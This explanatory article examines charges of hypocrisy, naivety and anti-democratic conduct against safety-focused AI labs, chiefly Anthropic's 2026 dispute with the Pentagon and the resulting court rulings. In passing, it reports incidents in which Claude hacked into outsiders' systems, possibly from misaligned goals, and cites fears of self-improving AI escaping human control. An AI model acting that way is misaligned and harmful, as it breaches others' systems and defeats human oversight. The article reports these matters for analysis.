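# Charges of hypocrisy, naivety and anti-democratic conduct against safety-focused AI labs

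## Who accuses safety-focused labs, and of what?

Safety-focused labs are companies that build the most capable AI models and say they exist partly to reduce the dangers of those models. The main examples are Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics have long doubted that a company can do both, and in 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over military uses of AI brought those doubts to a much wider audience.

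Critics make three main charges. The charge of hypocrisy is that the labs' commercial and military dealings contradict the values they profess. The charge of naivety is that the labs misjudge political power and expect a state to let them set conditions on a technology they describe as world-changing. The charge of anti-democratic conduct is that they make decisions that belong to elected governments or the public.

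Critics direct most of these charges at Anthropic, partly because it has made the strongest claims about its own good conduct. The other two labs also began with high-minded aims.

### What the labs set out to do

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Legg told an interviewer on the forum LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology.

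OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In the launch text, which Conn reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), its founders wrote that they wanted to advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". They mentioned safety there only as a limit on sharing, and their promise about money was firmer. The backers included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

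Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Former employees told Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that the group's main concern was that OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Altman played a part. The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social purpose in its charter. The programmer Willison (2026) published the purpose from the 2021 certificate, which is to "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity. This status obliges Anthropic to balance that purpose against shareholders' interests, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explained before the company's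 stock market listing. A duty to balance is weaker than a duty to put safety first, and shareholders now have more at stake. Nolan put the company's value at about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, on 19 November 2026.

Anthropic justifies building the technology it fears with a strategy that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the race to the top. The idea is that a company that behaves responsibly at the frontier can raise the standard for all its rivals. In an October 2026 reply to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei restated the idea and added that the strategy works far better for a company at the frontier than for one behind it. Anthropic may therefore see a more powerful model as part of the plan, while its critics may see it as a breach of faith.

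### Who grouped the charges, and why

Rob Wiblin, a defender of Anthropic, grouped the charges into hypocrisy, naivety and anti-democratic conduct. He set them out in order to rebut them in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (March 2026). Wiblin presents the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers in which they might do the most good. He has called for more government oversight of advanced AI for years, and he took Anthropic's side against the Pentagon. 80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that also supplied many of Anthropic's early employees.

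The dispute began when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions from its contract, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, a designation that bars suppliers from defence systems.

Wiblin attributed each charge to a prominent critic. For hypocrisy he quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had written that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was now against it. For naivety he cited Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson argued that if Amodei's own comparison of AI with nuclear weapons is right, a company building AI is building a power base to rival the US military, which no government will tolerate. He concluded that Anthropic had to accept a subservient position or expect the state to try to destroy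 it.

The third critic was Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, who asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He argued that even a contract term against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and he objected to a supplier having any say in those decisions.

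Wiblin chose arguments relevant to one dispute in one month, so his list is narrower than the criticism as a whole. It omits the oldest complaint against the labs, that they warn of a catastrophe while hurrying to build what might cause it. Andreessen raised a different question, whether people who wanted regulation may object to a particular act of government. So a reader could accept everything Wiblin says in reply to Andreessen and still think Anthropic hypocritical.

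### What the critics want

The critics are not a united group. Luckey and the Pentagon's leaders want fewer limits on what the armed forces may do with AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who made the designation, objected to the conditions under which Anthropic supplied the military, not to its supplying the military at all.

Opponents of AI regulation complain of scaremongering. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Johnston described a wave of social media accounts attacking people who warn about AI, including former lab employees. The accounts called the warnings a bought-and-paid-for campaign to promote left-wing or globalist agendas, or to entrench the power of OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston runs the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter scrutiny of AI companies, so he is describing his opponents. He accused industry insiders and political groups of amplifying the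 attacks for their own motives, but conceded that well-funded groups are trying to put their message about AI risk before the public.

Anti-war critics want no military work at all. Wilkins, in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (2026), reported that police arrested at least four protesters who had tried to block the door when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in New York. Protesters there condemned the company for supplying surveillance and military technology, and Wilkins connected their anger to the US military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the war against Iran. For them the two restrictions hardly count in Anthropic's favour, because they object to the company supplying such technology in the first place. Military work was one of several grievances. The organisers' press release dealt with pension savers who might bear the losses if AI shares collapsed,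 and Hendrix, in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (2026), listed climate campaigners, socialists and a community organising group among the protesters.

On the other side of the country that day, about a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices against its race towards more powerful models, according to Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026). They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. One of the speakers was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before he resigned in September. In a thread quoted by The State of AI, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

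Of Anthropic's critics, safety advocates such as Coxon are the closest to its own way of thinking, and some are among the harshest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. His report is anecdotal, but it does show how serious the split has become. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, made a more careful case under his forum name, So8res, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He admitted he was unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one might build it more safely than competitors would. But he argued that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and that Anthropic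 has not done this.

Other critics think the whole argument about catastrophe is a distraction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that since its first safety policy Anthropic had worried too much about distant disasters and too little about harm from today's systems. Her examples in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* ranged from ordinary chatbot errors to more serious harms. The article also noted that criminals had used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. Khlaaf called the company's reputation a "veneer of safety". She and Soares both think Anthropic fails on safety, but they disagree about what safety covers.

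No course of action would satisfy all of these people. If Anthropic had given up the two restrictions, Luckey would have got what he wanted, but the anti-war protesters would have had a stronger grievance. If it stopped training more powerful models, the San Francisco crowd would cheer, but those who regard the warnings as propaganda would object to the example it set. The demands conflict, but the factual claims behind them mostly do not, and several could be true together. Some defenders of a company in this position are therefore wrong to infer that it must be doing something right because every side attacks it.

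### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before the shares began trading, critics from most of these camps signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control and give a few people too much power, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and adds that the public should refuse to go along with a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

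The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement, according to Constantin in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026). But the centre wrote in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a coalition. The contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the centre, which fits Constantin's account better.

Ninety-two people appeared on the site as signatories on the first day, and Frank, in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026), counted about 430 by the following evening. They make odd company:

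- Soares signed, and so did Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Guillaume Verdon signed too, the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.
- Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes AI models for anyone to download. Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in the training of powerful models.
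- Émile Torres, a philosopher, is hostile to the AI safety movement itself, and in Torres's *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) put the publicity around Coxon's resignation down to an apparently coordinated effort by the movement's adherents. Johnston, who had written in defence of people who warn about AI, signed the same text.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and the economist and Nobel laureate Oliver Hart gave it academic credibility. Igor Babuschkin was less independent, since he co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI and now runs another AI company.

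Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", and the text allows for that by not demanding a pause, a law or an end to military contracts. A signatory who wants AI development stopped and one who wants it faster can both reject Anthropic's bid for power without saying what should happen instead. The list of signatories is therefore good evidence that distrust of Anthropic reaches well beyond any one faction, but poor evidence for any particular remedy. A signatory's eminence in mathematics or psychology also adds little to a claim about what Anthropic did to its safety policy.

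A company spokesperson answered the wider criticism in general terms in Nolan's article ten days later. The spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained "true to our vision". Amodei had gone into more detail with Calvin in October. He also wrote then that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism basically every day.

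### Company or supporters, motive or conduct

Much of the argument is confused because critics and defenders switch targets. Andreessen was mocking people who had called for regulation, while Thompson and Luckey were writing about Anthropic. The two groups overlap less than outsiders often assume. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," Adler said, and the San Francisco protesters would agree with him. Whether Anthropic broke a promise and whether an academic who wants AI regulated is a hypocrite are separate questions.

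The MisAnthropic Statement mixes charges about conduct with charges about motive, which need different evidence. The charge that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges concerns conduct. According to Constantin, the centre specifically alleges that in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules on which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new texts. No single document is likely to settle whether Anthropic talks about safety in order to attract investors, because that is a question about motive. Amodei pointed out to Calvin that one can suggest an ulterior motive for every sacrifice Anthropic has made in the name of safety. He is right, but a lab can just as easily offer a noble motive each time it retreats from a safety commitment.

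Calvin's own charges were mostly about conduct. He cited deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, the changes to the scaling policy, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. He also cited Anthropic's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked into outsiders' systems. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals in the model, a claim it later walked back. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the bill and the letter better. It remains unclear whether Anthropic wrote the letter carelessly or meant to play the incidents down.

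## When does a gap between words and deeds count as hypocrisy?

Almost everyone sometimes fails to do what they recommend, and most such failures are not hypocrisy. Critics of companies and politicians use the word for at least five different kinds of conduct. Some are much worse than others, and each takes a different kind of evidence to prove.

### Five things people call hypocrisy

The gravest form of hypocrisy is professing a belief one does not hold. Bloomfield's *The Character of the Hypocrite* gives the example of a politician who feigns religious faith to please voters. This form is also the hardest to prove, because nobody can inspect the politician's beliefs unless a diary or private message reveals them.

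Falling short of one's own standard is more ordinary. *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) describes someone who thinks eating meat is wrong but eats a plate of ribs when a friend takes her to the world's greatest barbecue. Aikin, a philosopher, calls this weakness, provided she admits the lapse and mostly keeps to her principle. If she regularly ate lunch there, he would doubt she meant what she said.

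A broken promise differs from a lapse because other people have relied on the promise. In 1988 George H. W. Bush promised voters no new taxes, and in 1990 he agreed to a budget that raised taxes. He may have been sincere in 1988, but a critic can prove from the public record alone that he broke the promise.

People also call it hypocrisy, usually wrongly, when someone openly changes their mind. Aikin requires the words and the deed to be close in time. In another of Aikin's examples, a man argues that God does not exist, and his friend objects that he cannot believe it because he was once an altar boy. If that was thirty years ago, there is no inconsistency to explain. A change of mind looks worse if it comes just when the old opinion starts to hurt the person's interests.

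The last of the five is blaming others for what one does oneself. Bloomfield's example is a diner who noisily slurps his soup while criticising a companion for chewing with an open mouth.

A single act may fit several of these descriptions. A company that drops a pledge may have changed its mind, broken a promise, or never meant the pledge, and its announcement will probably read much the same in each case. Sincerity is also harder to judge in a company because hundreds of people with different opinions work there. We can ask whether the company kept its promise, but a question about sincere belief has to be about particular people, usually its leaders.

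### What makes hypocrisy wrong

R. Jay Wallace, in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010), argued that the wrong of hypocrisy lies in the act of blaming. Everyone has an interest in being spared moral criticism, so anyone who blames another person takes on an obligation to examine their own conduct too. Hypocrites expose others to criticism while sheltering themselves from it, and so treat their own interest as more important than other people's. In Wallace's view, this violates the equal standing of persons, and hypocrites lose their standing to blame. For example, a dinner companion who chews with an open mouth can fairly object to being criticized by someone who slurps soup, even though the criticism is accurate.

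Wallace's account fits the soup-slurper better than the politician who fakes his faith, since the politician need not blame anyone. Isserow and Klein's *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (2017) proposes a broader account, in which hypocrites are people who have undermined their own claim to moral authority through a mismatch between their judgments and their actions. In their sense, someone has moral authority when a community takes their moral opinions especially seriously, consults them on hard cases, and is hurt by their disapproval. A person can claim this authority merely by moralising, and can have it on one subject but not another. The mismatch need not involve words. They think someone who gives money to Médecins Sans Frontières while buying shares in military contractors is arguably a hypocrite, even without having said anything about either.

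This helps to explain why a company that advertises its ethics attracts more charges of hypocrisy than one that does not. It also shows that the charge is a poor measure of harm. Isserow and Klein mention a rampaging outlaw who is not a hypocrite, because he has no moral authority to lose, but is much more dangerous than a vegan who secretly eats bacon. Similarly, a lab that promised nothing about safety could be worse than Anthropic without being open to this charge.

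Aikin disagrees with Isserow and Klein about how much misconduct makes someone a hypocrite. Aikin requires a regular habit, while Isserow and Klein think a single act can be enough. They disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Aikin is mainly asking whether a lapse shows that the speaker is insincere, and Isserow and Klein are asking whether the speaker may go on lecturing others. Counting lapses is a poor guide for companies in any case, because a company makes only a few very large decisions, and one of them can matter more than years of good habits.

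### A hypocrite can still be right

A father tells his son not to smoke because it is addictive and bad for his health, and the son points out that his father smokes. Logicians call this reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". It doesn't refute the warning, because the father's habit doesn't make smoking safe. Aikin adds that the habit even supports the warning, since the father's inability to stop doing what he thinks is bad for him is good evidence that smoking is addictive.

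Aikin thinks the son's complaint has some merit. If the father's smoking suggests that he does not mean what he says, someone who believed the warning only because he gave it has less reason to believe it. An insincere speaker may also have picked the evidence to suit the conclusion, so the arguments need closer checking. And if people with every means and motive to follow their own advice never do so, the advice may be unworkable.

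When a lab warns of catastrophe while building the technology, its conduct is a reason to stop taking the warning on trust, but it cannot show that the technology is safe. Nor does it weaken concerns based on experiments that outsiders can repeat.

Aikin also describes a case in which the mismatch is reasonable. During a train robbery, a passenger says that everyone should rush the robber together. He is not a hypocrite if he stays in his seat when nobody else moves, because he would be shot if he acted alone. A lab that says it would slow down if its rivals did is relying on the same reasoning. But the comparison holds only to the extent that the lab tries to get others to slow down too, and Soares's complaint about Anthropic was that it has not tried hard enough. The comparison is also weaker if the lab makes money while the race continues.

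### Why people dislike hypocrites

The psychologists Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) tested why people dislike hypocrites and argued in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that the reason is false signalling. When people condemn a wrong, listeners infer that they do not commit it themselves, so hypocrites get credit they have not earned.

The researchers ran five online studies using short invented stories. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, the first study had 619 participants and used stories about doping in a track team, cheating in a take-home chemistry exam, missing a deadline and being unfaithful to a partner. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct only when they did not know how the character behaved. In the second study, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than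 saying "I don't do that".

The third study compared people who had done the same wrong, such as downloading music illegally. Some had condemned it beforehand, some had falsely denied doing it, and some had said nothing. The 451 participants rated them on a sliding scale for qualities such as honesty and trustworthiness. The silent wrongdoers averaged about 45, the liars 36 and the hypocrites 32. The small gap between liars and hypocrites was not statistically significant when the study was repeated with 338 people, but that sample was too small to show whether the gap is real. Both groups again scored clearly lower than the silent wrongdoers.

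The fourth study is the most relevant to companies. It introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes committed it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth study, admitting to an unrelated but equally serious wrong did not help, which ruled out a general reward for confessing. Jordan concluded that people dislike hypocrites entirely because of the false signal. That is a strong conclusion to draw from invented characters whose wrongs were mostly minor and none of whom ran a company.

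Candour does not always help, either. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 people, in which speakers who said it is sometimes okay to lie, and behaved accordingly, could fare worse than hypocrites who rejected lying altogether. The two results are compatible, because an honest hypocrite upholds the standard and admits to breaking it, whereas Huppert's speakers relaxed the standard itself. If the pattern holds for companies, the public would forgive "we fell short" more readily than "the rule needs to be more flexible", even where the second is true.

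This gives companies a reason to make absolute promises, but those promises look worse if they are broken. Research led by Jacob Teeny and reported by Kellogg Insight found that the more certainty people express about a position, the more hypocritical they seem when they go back on it, apparently because observers are more surprised.

### Costly signals

Anyone can claim to hold a principle, so both critics and defenders look for costly signals, which are acts that show sincerity because an insincere actor would not make the sacrifice they require. Suppose an act requires a sacrifice *c* and brings a benefit *b*, including any gain in reputation, and that keeping to the principle is itself worth *v* to someone who believes in it. A sincere actor goes ahead if *b* + *v* is greater than *c*. An insincere actor goes ahead only if *b* alone is greater than *c*. The act is therefore evidence of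 sincerity only when *c* is greater than *b* but less than *b* + *v*.

The size of a sacrifice does not by itself show why a company made it. In 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes, which had brought in about $2 billion a year, and renamed itself CVS Health. But the company also wanted to become a health-care business, and selling cigarettes worked against that. Concern for smokers and business strategy would each have led it to the same decision. The motive matters less to customers, who could not buy cigarettes there either way, than to someone deciding whether to trust the company's next promise.

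Appearances can mislead even when people make sacrifices. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), whose work Kim and Zuckerman Sivan summarise, argued that people who enforce a norm on others look more sincere than those who do not, but are more likely to have broken it in private.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two restrictions is the obvious candidate for a costly signal among the labs. The refusal put much of its business at risk, but it also won the company support. Wiblin noted that its competitors OpenAI and Microsoft backed its court case, and he estimated that something like 90% of the tech industry opposed the Pentagon's use of the designation, though he gave no source for the figure. If Anthropic's leaders expected to lose the business and gain little when they refused, the refusal is good evidence of sincerity. If they expected the support, it is weaker evidence, though it would still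 be a mistake to infer that they refused in order to win it.

### Andreessen's charge, worked through

When Andreessen jibed that "every single person" who had wanted government control of AI now opposes it, he was implying that their earlier opinion was insincere, or that they had dropped it as soon as it became inconvenient. He was comparing two opinions, not accusing anyone of failing to act on a belief.

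Wiblin felt that this was aimed at people like him. He replied that someone can want public oversight of how companies train the most advanced AI and still object when the government pressures one of them into allowing mass surveillance. Similarly, he said, someone who supports a law letting the fire chief close streets for public safety isn't a hypocrite for objecting if the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to let people through. Wiblin argued that Andreessen had reduced many separate questions to whether one wants more or less government control.

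The fire chief example shows that the two opinions are compatible, but it is a little too easy. A chief who takes bribes is plainly abusing the office, whereas the dispute here was over whether the Pentagon had abused its powers. Wiblin's second example is fairer. Someone may think that cities should decide on zoning and also that the current mayor, who blocks all new housing, is doing harm. The mayor is acting within his powers, and Wiblin concedes that someone who holds both views faces a real tension between the best procedure and the best outcome. He thinks it reasonable to weigh one against the other. That is reasonable if the person admitted beforehand that outcomes count, but someone who had always said that the procedure must decide, whatever the result, has more to explain.

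Andreessen's charge could hold here, but he would have to name a person and quote an earlier statement broad enough to cover the case, such as that elected officials, and never companies, should decide how the armed forces use AI. He would also have to show the same person defending Anthropic's refusal without explaining the exception. It would help to know what that person would have said if a president they admired had made the demand, or if a company they distrusted had refused it. Andreessen named nobody. He made his claim about every single person, and Wiblin, who still thinks governments must help to govern AI, is a counterexample.

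A milder criticism has more merit. A reader commenting on Wiblin's text on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that many people in the movement had become increasingly uncritical of Anthropic simply because it was standing up to an obviously bad actor. Such partisanship is a fault, but Andreessen alleged a different one.

The charge of changing sides also fails against Andreessen unless he endorsed the Pentagon's demand, because pointing out an inconsistency in others does not commit him to supporting the Pentagon. The charge would rest on his interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, transcribed in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. He said there that officials had described plans for "full government control" of AI in meetings he called the most alarming he had ever attended.

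Arguments like this one are common because people disagree about which cases are alike. In *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy*, Silver and Berman (2024) report three experiments with 2,599 people, which found that people look for parallels when they want to attack an enemy and for differences when they want to defend an ally. As one would expect, Andreessen found a parallel and Wiblin found differences. But Wiblin's differences are real, and they answer the charge as Andreessen made it.

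For a company with a public record, the useful tests are these:

- Find the exact words, and check that they cover the act in question. A company that rejects one use of its technology has not promised to reject every use.
- Ask what changed between the statement and the act, and whether the company had already said what it would do in those circumstances.
- If the company dropped a standard, find out whether it said so before others noticed, and whether it went on taking credit for the old one.
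- See whether it condemns its rivals for the same conduct.
- Where it made a sacrifice, compare the cost with what it could have expected to gain at the time.
- Imagine the same act by a company one likes less, or more, and see whether the verdict changes.
- Judge its factual claims, including its warnings, on evidence that does not depend on its sincerity.

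## What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

The dispute over the two restrictions is well documented because Anthropic sued and the government had to file its internal records in court. Judge Rita Lin set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Some of those facts come from sworn statements by Anthropic staff, which she accepted because the government did not contest them.

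### A trusted supplier

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. A month later Anthropic agreed with the government's central purchasing agency to supply Claude Gov to all three branches.

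The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes block it. On Claude Gov, the monitoring system only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for the Pentagon and relied on the contract alone. That policy had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which the ordinary policy restricted.

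The Pentagon granted the clearance while those restrictions were in force and recorded no supply chain concern about the company before 2 March 2026. So it was the Pentagon that wanted to change the terms, and Anthropic did not impose new conditions on a customer that already depended on it.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it must drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. From December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

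Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people much. On autonomous warfare, it believed Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be very grave. Anthropic is well placed to judge the limits of its own product, but it has no special authority on whether American law is adequate.

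In an email of 15 January, Amodei presented both restrictions as technical advice and said Anthropic was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. But Anthropic also said that giving them up would "contradict our deeply held values". So its refusal was partly moral, and the Pentagon was right to see it that way.

On 9 January Hegseth had already ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The order appeared in a memorandum under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Later that month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

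The two men met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure, but he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its affiliates or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

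On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

### The order and the designation

President Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. In a post on Truth Social, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

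A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

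Agencies with no part in the dispute complied at once. The federal housing finance regulator stopped using Claude, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

The formal justification came afterwards. On Monday 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the designation. Michael gave these reasons:

- Anthropic had insisted on terms narrower than the law required.
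- It had asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions.
- It had used the negotiations for publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- One of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic put before the appeals court identified this as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

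Michael concluded from this that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The second and fourth reasons are weaker than they sound. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other control over operations. Still, an officer who must call a supplier for permission mid-operation could fairly describe that as a veto, though only over the two restricted uses. The record does not show what the executive asked about the raid or why, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

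Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It made this estimate while asking a court for protection, but the government did not rebut it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

### Why two courts ruled

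Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws at once, and a company must challenge each designation in a different court. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that a challenge under the 2018 law goes to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice. Anthropic challenged the other designation in an ordinary trial court, where it also challenged Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. It filed both cases on 9 March.

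| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
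| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March Lin blocked all the measures before her until she could decide the case. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law, so that designation stayed in force throughout. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

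### Judge Lin's ruling

By the time Lin gave her final ruling, the government had abandoned its most alarming claim. Michael had told her in a declaration of 17 March that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic's staff had replied that once the Pentagon deploys the model, the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down, or see what users type. Claude cannot be updated like ordinary software, so Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

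The government offered nothing to contradict this. In a second declaration a week later, Michael mentioned only the risk from new versions. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect.

The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, whose hostility meant it might secretly "poison" a future version of its software. Lin replied that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip something harmful into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public. She held that Section 3252 is about an adversary's covert acts, and that being stubborn about a contract does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

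She also found that the Pentagon had not followed required procedures. Its own rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they were inadequate. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that discussed no milder measures.

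On free speech, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial motive for the punishment, and whether the government would have done the same without them. She relied on Hegseth's and Trump's own words, the complaints about the press in Michael's memo, and the fact that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, Michael had continued negotiating, and since April the government had discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model.

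The timing is less conclusive than Lin suggests. Amodei refused the contract terms and criticised them publicly in the same statement, so the punishment a day later could have been for either. The breadth of the measures is better evidence, because a disagreement over military contract terms does not explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not do business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors. Its lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin reasonably concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms.

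Lin also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. The company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued, and could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about how Claude works if asked. She saw no emergency that would excuse the lack of notice.

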